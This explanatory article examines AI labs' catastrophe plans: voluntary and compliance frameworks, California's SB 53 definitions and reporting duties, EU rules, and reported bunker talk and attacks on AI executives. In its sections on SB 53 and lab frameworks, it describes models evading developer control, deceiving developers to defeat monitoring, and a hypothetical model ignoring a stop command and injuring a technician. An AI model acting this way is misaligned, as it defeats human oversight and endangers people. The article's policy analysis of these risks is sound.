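# Whose safety AI labs' plans for a catastrophe protect

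## What plans do AI labs have for a catastrophe, and what does it mean to be protected by one?

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. They make plans in case a model helps someone build a biological weapon, breaks into the computers that run a power grid, or escapes its developer's control. Some of these plans are public, either because a lab chose to publish them or because lawmakers in California and the European Union began to demand it. Labs mostly haven't published the procedures their staff would follow during an emergency.

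The plans also differ in whom they protect. A lab may hold back a dangerous model to protect the public, secure its servers to protect the company, and warn a few business partners about a problem before it tells anyone else.

### Five kinds of plan

Labs give similar titles to documents with different legal weight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a legal compliance document, while Microsoft uses the same title for its voluntary safety policy. It is therefore more useful to sort the plans by who wrote them, how public they are and how binding they are than by title.

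| Kind of plan | Who writes it | Is it public? | Does it bind the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Safety staff and executives, usually with the board | Yes | Only by the lab's own choice |
| Compliance framework | Legal, safety and security staff | Yes, with redactions | Yes; in California a large lab that breaks its own framework risks a fine |
| Incident response plan | Safety and security teams | In outline at most | Some reporting duties are law; the rest is internal procedure |
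| Security and continuity plans | Security and operations staff | Security in part, continuity rarely | In part, through law, contracts and outside audits |
| Plans to shelter people | Leaders, informally | No | No |

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities could cause severe harm and what the lab will do about them. In most frameworks, the lab names a capability threshold, such as the ability to guide someone with basic scientific training through making a biological weapon, and tests new models against it. The lab promises to add stronger protections before releasing a model that reaches the threshold and, in some cases, before training it further. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve companies described measures against misuse of released models,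 nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions under which they would halt development.

No outside authority directly enforces such a policy. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

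A compliance framework is a separate published document in which a lab shows how it meets its legal duties. In December 2025, Anthropic said it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to state what the company considers best practice. OpenAI (2026) made the same division when it published its compliance framework on 28 May, keeping its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. Lawyers are more involved in the compliance documents. At OpenAI, safety, security and executive leaders may propose changes to the compliance framework, but the legal department oversees the process and decides which updates the framework needs.

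An incident response plan is the internal procedure for detecting, containing and reporting a failure or misuse of AI. OpenAI has two, one for AI safety incidents and one for cybersecurity, and describes the first in a two-page outline. A warning may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff decide whether the event qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then contain it and look for the cause, and the company determines whether it must tell an authority. The outline gives the order of these steps, but not how severe an incident must be before anyone acts or which people outside the company would be notified.

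Security plans protect a lab's systems and secrets, above all its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. Continuity plans are meant to keep the company's services, data and decision-making running through a disruption such as a power failure or an attack. Labs publish parts of their security plans because California's law requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. The law doesn't require a similar description of their continuity plans.

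Plans to shelter people can hardly be called plans. They are known mainly from a reported remark at OpenAI about a bunker, and they have no formal status in any law or published framework.

### From voluntary policies to law

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic 2026). METR had introduced the idea of such policies earlier that year. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally defined levels of capability and matched each to a set of required protections, which it called AI Safety Levels. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

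At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish policies of this type, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as the specialised labs.

California then made part of this practice mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have regulated the largest models, and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The result was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its compliance plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's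 *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and manages the risks of models it uses only internally.

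Unusually, the law has each lab write the rules that the state then holds it to. A lab that violates its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. For a company just over the law's revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A lab may rewrite its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

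Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no mechanism to verify compliance and does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found. The second objection needs a small qualification, because a lab that has promised in its framework to reduce such a risk must do so while the promise is in effect. But the legislature set no minimum for what a lab must promise, so a cautious lawyer has some reason to advise promising little.

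The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice describes how they can meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. The Code is more specific than SB 53 in places. For example, signatories must define measurable tiers for each large-scale risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules give the public the full text of a company's plan. OpenAI uses its compliance framework as the public summary of a longer document that it keeps for the Code.

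The voluntary policies kept changing after the laws passed. In December 2025 Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because, it said, labs could no longer abandon such commitments "quietly". It openly dropped one of its own in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other labs did. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has listed its own plans separately from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. SB 53 did not prevent the change, because the commitment was in the voluntary policy. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, even if many readers took it for a binding promise.

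Labs can also do more than their documents require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), presented its recent measures as voluntary first steps and called for legislation on risk assessment, auditing and the pace of development. Until such a law exists, the public depends on the company choosing to continue these measures.

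Not every lab has a framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026 in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not, and the institute urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. xAI's framework received only a D, and the institute found no procedure at the company that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

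### Four tests of protection

To say that a plan "protects the public" can mean several things, some of them worth much more than others. Four questions help to separate them:

1. Does harm to this group count in the plan?
2. Does a threat to the group oblige the lab to act?
3. Does anyone warn the group in time?
4. Does the group get a means of defence, or redress afterwards?

A protected party is any group for which at least one answer is yes. The possible groups are the lab's ordinary staff, its leaders and key researchers, its customers and chosen partners, the public, and the company itself, with its investors. Leaders and key researchers are listed separately from other staff because a company may think it cannot carry on without them. The public at home and the public abroad should also be considered separately, because alerting the lab's own government does not alert other governments.

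An invented incident shows how the answers can differ. Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model from a lab in California, and the model is very good at breaking into the control software of water-treatment plants. The lab discovers the theft on Monday, cuts off outside access to its servers and tells all staff to change their passwords. On Tuesday it sends a fix for the software to three water companies that already test its products. On Friday the intruder sets the model to attack a fourth company's plant and leaves it running unattended. Two hundred people in the town the plant serves become seriously ill. The lab then files a report with the state, which keeps it confidential.

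The answers to the first two questions favour the townspeople. Their injuries count because more than 50 people were hurt, and the theft that endangered them set off a response. But nobody warned them or their water company, or sent them the fix. Redress is also doubtful, because they cannot sue under SB 53, although they keep any rights they have under other laws. The three partner companies received both a warning and a defence. A fall in the value of the investors' shares does not count as damage under SB 53, yet the lab's first action, on Monday morning, was to secure the asset on which that value depends. The staff learned of the theft at once, but the instruction they received protected the company's systems more than it protected them.

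If the lab had kept the weights safe, everyone in the story would have benefited, whether or not the lab had thought of them. A threshold that stops a dangerous release also protects the engineer, the customer and the stranger abroad alike. Such preventive measures are therefore weak evidence of whom a lab would put first. Warnings, software fixes, early access and shelter are better evidence, because a lab can give them to some people and not to others.

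### What public documents cannot show

The main difficulty in reading these plans is that a lab may have private plans that its public documents do not mention. OpenAI's compliance framework does not cover business continuity or shelter for staff, but OpenAI may still have a continuity plan, as companies of its size ordinarily do. California law does not require labs to address either subject, so they have no legal reason to include them. Z.ai had no published framework, yet the Future of Life Institute credited it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure".

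Readers can see when a lab has redacted part of a document, but they have no sign of a plan that the lab never mentioned. The California Legislature allows a lab to redact trade secrets and details that bear on cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The lab must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic promises something similar for its Risk Reports, the assessments of its models that it publishes every three to six months.

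Positive statements deserve more weight, though not full weight. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and its wording covers voluntary policies as well as compliance documents. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A published promise is therefore fair evidence of what a lab was willing to say under some legal risk, but weaker evidence of what its staff would do in an emergency.

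## Whose deaths and losses count as a catastrophe?

Whether a plan counts harm to a group usually depends on a definition of catastrophe near the front of the document. Lawmakers and labs use these definitions to decide which dangers a lab should test for, guard against and report. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 51 deaths or serious injuries, OpenAI's voluntary safety framework sets it at thousands, and Anthropic's gives no number.

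Besides setting a number, lawmakers and labs limit the kinds of event that can count as a catastrophe, and some also list exclusions. These limits can leave out more victims than the number does.

### California's definition

In SB 53, the California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold.

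All of the harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

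A lab's engineers, its customers and strangers all count equally under the definition, and they do not have to live in California or the United States. If a model evaded its developer's control and killed 51 of the developer's employees, the incident would meet the threshold just as it would if 51 members of the public had died. In practice, equal counting may help employees less than it helps the public, because few accidents inside a lab would seriously hurt 51 people at once.

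The list of events is more selective. Suppose a group of hospitals uses a frontier model to calculate drug doses, and a faulty update to the system kills 60 patients overnight. The model has neither helped anyone build a weapon nor attacked a computer network. A person who made the same mistake in good faith would not normally be guilty of murder or assault, and the hospitals could have switched the model off at any time. The deaths would probably fall outside the definition, even though they exceed its threshold for deaths.

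Victims of cyberattacks face a similar difficulty. Their deaths can count if a criminal gives a model a target and leaves it to attack a power company alone, but probably not if the criminal closely supervises each step, because the attack then has meaningful human oversight. The Legislature did not require a lack of oversight for weapons, where expert-level help to a human is enough. OpenAI closed most of the gap for its own models by including in its compliance framework the risk that a model makes large cyberattacks easier for human attackers.

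The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable, so it also leaves out the victims of dangers that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, however many there are.

The law covers both tangible and intangible property, with no exception for the developer's own. If a model evaded control and wrecked $1.2 billion worth of its developer's servers, the loss would meet the threshold even if no one were injured. This part of the law therefore protects the company as well as the public.

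### What the law excludes

The Legislature excluded four kinds of loss or risk.

A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage to property. This leaves out the losses of a lab's investors, and of employees paid partly in shares, when the lab's shares fall. The exclusion applies to shares in any company, so it also leaves out the losses of a retired teacher whose pension fund shrinks when a cyberattack causes the stock market to fall. It prevents a company from treating a drop in its own share price as a public catastrophe, but damage to the company's buildings, equipment and other property still counts.

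SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. This leaves out people whom a federal agency might lawfully kill or injure while using a frontier model, such as foreign civilians near a military target. The exclusion does not cover unlawful federal activity or the activity of state or foreign governments. A separate provision makes SB 53 give way where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. The exclusion may exist because a state has little power to regulate the federal government. Under it, a lab can comply fully with SB 53 without assessing how many people a lawful federal military use of its model might kill.

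A third exclusion covers information that is already public. Suppose a model repeats instructions for making a poison gas from a chemistry textbook, and an attacker uses them to kill 60 people. If the attacker could have found substantially the same instructions in a library, the risk from that output does not count. The argument for this rule is that the model added little to what the attacker could already learn. But the rule also leaves out the victims of attackers who would never have found the textbook or known which page to read.

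The wording limits this exclusion in two useful ways. The public version must be in a "substantially similar form", so a developer would struggle to apply the exclusion to a model that combined fragments from dozens of papers into a working plan. The public source must also be something other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model), so a lab cannot excuse its model's answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

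The remaining exclusion applies when a frontier model is combined with other software and does not materially contribute to the harm. If a factory's control program fails and causes an explosion, the developer of a model that only wrote the factory's weekly reports is not responsible for a catastrophic risk under SB 53. This probably excludes few additional people, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

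People whom these exclusions leave out may still be able to sue under other laws, for negligence for example.

### Four incidents under SB 53

A developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
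- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count.

Four invented incidents show how this list works.

In the first case, a model that operates a lab's robotic equipment ignores a command to stop and breaks a technician's wrist. The developer must report it because a loss of control has caused bodily injury. A single injury is enough, even if it isn't serious and the injured person works for the lab.

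The difficult question would be whether the lab had lost control, since SB 53 does not define loss of control. OpenAI uses the term for situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines it more narrowly, as people having lost control with no feasible means of regaining it. If a colleague cut the power a minute after the accident, the event might fit OpenAI's definition but would not fit Meta's. A lab's own definition does not determine what the law means, but it could affect whether the lab reports the event, because the lab makes that decision first.

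In the second, much worse incident, a group of attackers uses expert-level help from a model to make a chemical weapon, which kills 40 people, seriously injures five and causes $10 million in damage. The 45 victims fall short of the threshold of more than 50 people, and the damage is far below $1 billion, so on the plain reading of the law the developer does not have to report the attack. A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk did exist, because the weapon might have killed hundreds, and that the 40 deaths were the harm that followed when it materialised. The text does not clearly rule out this wider reading, but a developer deciding whether to report would have a reasonable case for the narrower one. If the attackers had used stolen model weights, the developer would have to report the incident, because a theft of weights that results in even one death is reportable.

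In the third incident, a model gives absurd answers during a public demonstration, and the company that built it loses $2 billion in market value. The loss is twice the property threshold in SB 53, but it doesn't count because a fall in share value is not a loss of property under the law. If the same fault erased $1.1 billion worth of customers' data, the loss would exceed the threshold, but the event would still have to be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

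In the fourth incident, an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model, and nobody is hurt. This is not a critical safety incident under the reporting section, which covers theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. The theft can become reportable later if the intruder uses the model and someone is injured. In the earlier example of the attack on a town's water plant, SB 53 did not require the lab to report anything when it discovered the theft on Monday. The duty to report arose after people fell ill on Friday.

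The part of SB 53 that protects employees who raise concerns uses a broader definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it results in damage to or loss of property. The developer itself could obviously suffer such a loss, but the law does not explain how to value stolen weights when the developer still has the original. The broader definition does not expand the duty to report incidents to the state.

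Taken literally, then, the law requires a report about a technician's broken wrist but not about a chemical attack that killed 40 people. The difference makes more sense if the reports are mainly meant to warn officials that developers are losing control of their models. The Legislature wrote in its findings that timely reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A model that ignores a stop command may be an early sign of a much larger problem, but a model that has helped kill 40 people is also an early sign, and so is the theft of a dangerous model. The stated purpose does not explain why the law requires a report about only the first.

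### The definitions labs wrote for themselves

Labs can define a catastrophe however they choose in their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the highest explicit numbers. There is no number for deaths or money in Meta's framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, or Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. The table also includes SB 53 and OpenAI's compliance framework for comparison.

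| Definition | People | Money | Limit on slow or scattered harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Single incident |
| OpenAI, compliance framework | More than 50 dead, as one example | $1 billion in property, as one example | Single incident, for the example with numbers |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Immediate or beyond remedy |
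| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No number | No number | None stated |
| Google, version 3.1 | No number | No number | None stated |
| Meta, version 2 | No number | No number | Immediate or beyond remedy |
| xAI, June 2026 | No number | No number | None stated |

OpenAI acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" only $200 billion, the Preparedness Framework's threshold is 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money than the compliance framework's. The Preparedness Framework is the older of the two but is still in use. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, OpenAI reported that Astra was its first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

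In its compliance framework, OpenAI mentions more than 50 fatalities but not serious injuries, which SB 53 also counts. The omission probably has little effect, because OpenAI introduces the figure with the word "including", which makes it an example and not a limit, and says elsewhere in the document that its definition covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. An attack that blinded 60 people and killed none would therefore still count.

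The money figures also measure different things. SB 53 covers property and excludes share values. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to "economic damage", which could include lost wages, lost trade and perhaps a collapse in share prices. If a worker loses a year's income because a cyberattack closes a port, that is the type of loss OpenAI counts, provided total losses are enormous. It is less clear that the worker has lost "property" under SB 53.

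Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms that advanced AI could cause, and does not tie the term to any legal definition. Its examples are existential threats, meaning dangers to humanity's survival or long-term future, and deep disruption of the systems on which the whole world depends. For new types of chemical and biological weapons, its benchmark is an event with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. A gas attack that killed 500 people would fall far below that benchmark.

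In other respects Anthropic's definition is wider than California's. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage and so substantially and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. It can apply before anybody has been hurt. Another concerns research so fast that it could upset the balance of power between countries. That would mainly affect states and people who might live through a later conflict, none of whom would be included in a count of deaths from a single incident.

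Google uses two levels of harm, "severe" and "significant", and defines neither. A model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" when it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections, and a "Tracked Capability Level" when the possible harm is significant but not severe. Google introduced the lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in April 2026. It might cover an attack that killed 40 people, which SB 53 does not cover, but nobody outside Google can be sure without a definition of "significant". Google has not set a lower level for cyber risks, so victims of a moderately large cyberattack have no equivalent protection.

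Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent. It published the current version of its framework on 8 April 2026, as it announced in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). To be included, an outcome must meet four criteria:

1. Meta can describe a plausible chain of events that leads to it.
2. The harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
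3. People could not bring it about in the same way today without general-purpose AI.
4. The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

The outcomes that Meta lists are broader than these criteria suggest. One is large financial losses from automated fraud and scams. These losses fall on thousands of separate victims, often over weeks or months, so they would be hard to count under SB 53, which requires a single incident. Another is the theft of a company's most valuable intellectual property, which puts businesses among the protected parties. For loss of control, Meta treats losing its ability to test a model before release, or to monitor it afterwards, as the outcome to prevent, because it assumes that serious harm would eventually follow. It does not try to count the victims of that harm.

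xAI changed its approach within six months. The framework that xAI (2025) dated 31 December covered catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, along with other risks. In the June 2026 version, the company adopted the vocabulary of the EU's Code of Practice and dropped the reference to California's definition. It now describes harms to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole". This change does not affect xAI's duties under SB 53, which apply whatever terms a company prefers. It does bring in people whom a count of deaths would miss, such as voters whom a manipulation campaign deceives.

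The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum number of victims for the "systemic risks" it covers, which are large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, including risks to fundamental rights. Its threshold for a "serious incident" is far lower than California's, since the death of one person, or serious harm to one person's health, can be enough. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments modeled on California's law.

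### Are high thresholds justified?

A high threshold helps a lab concentrate on the worst dangers, and OpenAI justifies its own on the grounds that the most severe risks should get attention that matches their size. The argument is strongest for harms that are unlikely but enormous. If a model adds a 1 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people, it adds 1,000 expected deaths, the same number as 20 incidents that each kill 50. Staff busy with frequent small problems could easily neglect the risk of that attack, because on most days they would see no sign of it.

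Labs also need duties they can carry out. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can measure the capabilities behind it. A lab can test whether its model gives a beginner useful help with a known pathogen, but it is much harder to test before release whether a model will make millions of users slightly lonelier or worse informed. A company will also accept expensive obligations in advance, such as halting development, only if the trigger is clear and serious.

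People whose losses would be too small to count as a catastrophe still benefit from many of the protections meant to prevent one, because labs act on a model's capabilities without waiting for deaths. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions because GPT-6 Astra's capabilities had reached the company's Critical level. Those protections should help a dentist's office with a vulnerable computer as well as a national power grid.

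Labs still do some work on smaller harms. Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and Meta to its other safety processes. But these efforts have a weaker legal basis, because SB 53's penalty for breaking a published framework does not apply when a company neglects a programme on lesser harms that it keeps outside the framework.

The single-incident requirement is the hardest part of SB 53's definition to defend. If bad advice from a model contributed to one death a week in different cities, 104 people would be dead after two years, more than twice the law's threshold, but no single incident would have harmed more than one of them. OpenAI and Meta exclude slow harms more openly, by requiring that a harm be immediate or beyond remedy. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms fail this test because they "unfold gradually" or can be partly repaired. A partial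 repair may still leave some victims without help.

Slow and scattered harms are difficult to measure, but labs' frameworks already include some of them. Meta's has a provision on scams, and Google's has a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, although Google describes the level as exploratory and notes that such harms develop more slowly than others. These provisions weaken the claim that a workable framework can cover only sudden disasters.

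Fixed thresholds also favour some communities over others. A village of 45 people could lose every inhabitant without reaching the 50-person threshold. To reach the $1 billion property threshold, an attack would have to destroy 2,500 homes worth $400,000 each, or 20,000 homes worth $50,000 each. Damage to a wealthy suburb would therefore reach it sooner than damage to a poor region, and damage to a data centre full of AI chips sooner than either. Also counting people who lost their homes or drinking water would reduce this bias.

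These objections are strongest when the duty costs companies little. A company can reasonably ask for a high threshold before it has to stop training a model, because stopping could cost it a great deal and might be a mistake. A confidential report to the state costs very little and could help officials recognise a pattern before the next attack. California could keep its definition of catastrophic risk for the expensive duties and still require reports of any death that a model materially helped to cause, and of any theft of a frontier model's weights. Officials would then learn of the chemical attack that killed 40 people, though they would also receive more reports, some of them trivial.

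By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the law doesn't require it to do the same for the definition of catastrophic risk.

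## Have labs planned to shelter their own staff and leaders?

The best-documented talk of a shelter at an AI lab comes from OpenAI in 2023, but no public evidence shows that the company built anything. Companies that develop AI are known to pay for more ordinary protection, mostly guards and home security for a few executives.

### The bunker remark at OpenAI

In the summer of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, met a group of new researchers. He believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent. The term usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. "Once we all get into the bunker," Sutskever began, and a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he replied, adding that entry would be optional.

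The journalist Karen Hao reported the exchange in a 2025 article for The Atlantic, adapted from her book *Empire of AI*. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces the passage. Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. A researcher who attended the meeting gave her the opening words, and two other people confirmed that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker. In the passage, Hao does not say whether those two attended the meeting, so the evidence that Sutskever often talked about a bunker is stronger than the evidence for his exact words that day.

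In Hao's paraphrase, he reasoned that governments around the world would want such a powerful technology, and that the core scientists working on it would need protection. It is unclear how many people he meant. "We all" could include the recruits he was speaking to, while "core scientists" might mean a few dozen people. In the exchange Hao reported, he did not mention the scientists' families, OpenAI's other staff or the people of San Francisco.

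The researcher also told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "literally, a rapture". If that is right, Sutskever may have talked about the bunker partly to convey how momentous he thought AGI would be. But he had a practical reason for it and raised it more than once, so it is hard to dismiss as a joke.

There is much less evidence of an actual project. A company that intended to build a shelter would need a site, a budget and a way to decide who could enter, and Hao's passage mentions none of these. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, treated the shelter as part of Sutskever's plans but also reported no construction. They asked OpenAI and Sutskever for comment outside normal working hours and received no reply.

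Sutskever led OpenAI's research and sat on its board, so his words mattered more than a junior employee's. But there is no public evidence that the board or the chief executive, Sam Altman, approved the idea. Sutskever took part in the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023 and left the company within a year, so the bunker lost its main advocate. A secret shelter can't be ruled out, since it would leave little public evidence. But the available evidence shows only that a senior leader repeated the idea to colleagues, which isn't enough to call it a company plan.

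### What could a bunker protect against?

Sutskever said he worried about human conflict over the technology. A reinforced building with guards could protect researchers from a bomb, an armed gang or a kidnapping attempt, at least until the police or the army arrived. It would be less useful against a government that could cut off the building's supplies and wait. The lab's own government could order the researchers to come out. A foreign government might also ignore the researchers and have its spies copy the lab's model weights over a network.

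In *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin (2026) wrote in November that OpenAI and Anthropic were working to counter foreign spies, and that OpenAI had reportedly hired from the CIA. These hires address part of the danger Sutskever described, but they mainly protect the labs' secrets, whereas he was talking about the scientists themselves.

Social breakdown is a second danger, and a well-stocked shelter could help for a while. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a region's electricity and water for three months. A hundred people would need 27,000 meals and, at four litres each per day for drinking and cooking, 36,000 litres of water. A rich company could easily store that much, but sheltering gets harder the longer it lasts. Business Insider reported that Douglas Rushkoff, who wrote a book about the preparations of the ultra-rich, thought bunkers would probably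 fail to protect their occupants in a true doomsday, because closed ecosystems are fragile and contamination can get in.

To keep working, a lab would also need more than surviving scientists. Researchers need large data centres to train a frontier model or study one closely, and those data centres need a great deal of electricity. A bunker with beds and food would preserve the researchers' knowledge, but they could do little with it until someone restored the power outside.

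The third danger is the AI itself, and a bunker would offer very little protection from it. At a Wall Street Journal event in October 2023, an interviewer asked Altman whether he had a bunker because of his concerns about AI. Altman said, "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong," and called the question ridiculous. If a model escaped its developer's control, copies of it could be running in several countries, and a bunker for the developer's staff would not stop them. The staff could no longer help stop the model if they cut their connection to the outside world, but keeping the connection might let the model reach their systems too.

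A partial exception is a dangerous virus released with a model's help. People already in a sealed shelter might avoid the first wave of infection, as in any other pandemic, but the shelter would have no effect on the model. Any time this gained would be valuable only if someone, inside or outside, could use it to bring the model back under control.

### Altman's private preparations

People often mention Sutskever's remark together with Altman's own preparations, which are older. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide (a drug that protects the thyroid gland from some radiation), antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks, and land at Big Sur on the California coast that he could fly to (quoted in SFist, 2016). His backup plan for a pandemic was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

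OpenAI was less than a year old at the time, and Altman did not leave the start-up investor Y Combinator to run it full-time until 2019, according to Fortune (2023). Besides an attack by AI, he discussed a lethal synthetic virus and a nuclear war over scarce resources. He told Business Insider by email that there was "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for", meaning a very unlikely but very bad outcome.

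He has since described his property in more modest terms. At the 2023 event he said he had "structures" but not a bunker. Later, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he said he had heavily reinforced concrete basements but nothing he would call a bunker, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI CEO reveals his safety plan amid ‘people dropping bombs again'*.

These accounts describe one man's supplies, land and home, and none shows that OpenAI paid for them or that any employee could use them. People who don't build AI also make such preparations. By 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the American company Rising S had sold 232 high-end bunkers, 200 of them ordered in the previous five years.

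### Attacks on labs and what companies spend on security

By 2026 AI executives faced real physical danger. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later he allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). ABC7 News' *TX man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) reports that, according to court documents, he tried to hit the building's glass with a chair, and that he allegedly had kerosene in his backpack.

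The man had written about the risk AI posed to humanity, and prosecutors allege that he meant to kill Altman. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* that he was carrying a document naming other AI executives when police arrested him. Two days later, two people allegedly fired at the house from a car, although it is unclear whether Altman was their target. Altman responded to the first attack in a blog post, accepting that fear of AI was justified and asking people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

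On 15 April a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby. He had an envelope with a senior executive's name on it, and told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Public AI Blow Back*. It is unclear from his words whether he was making a threat or passing one on.

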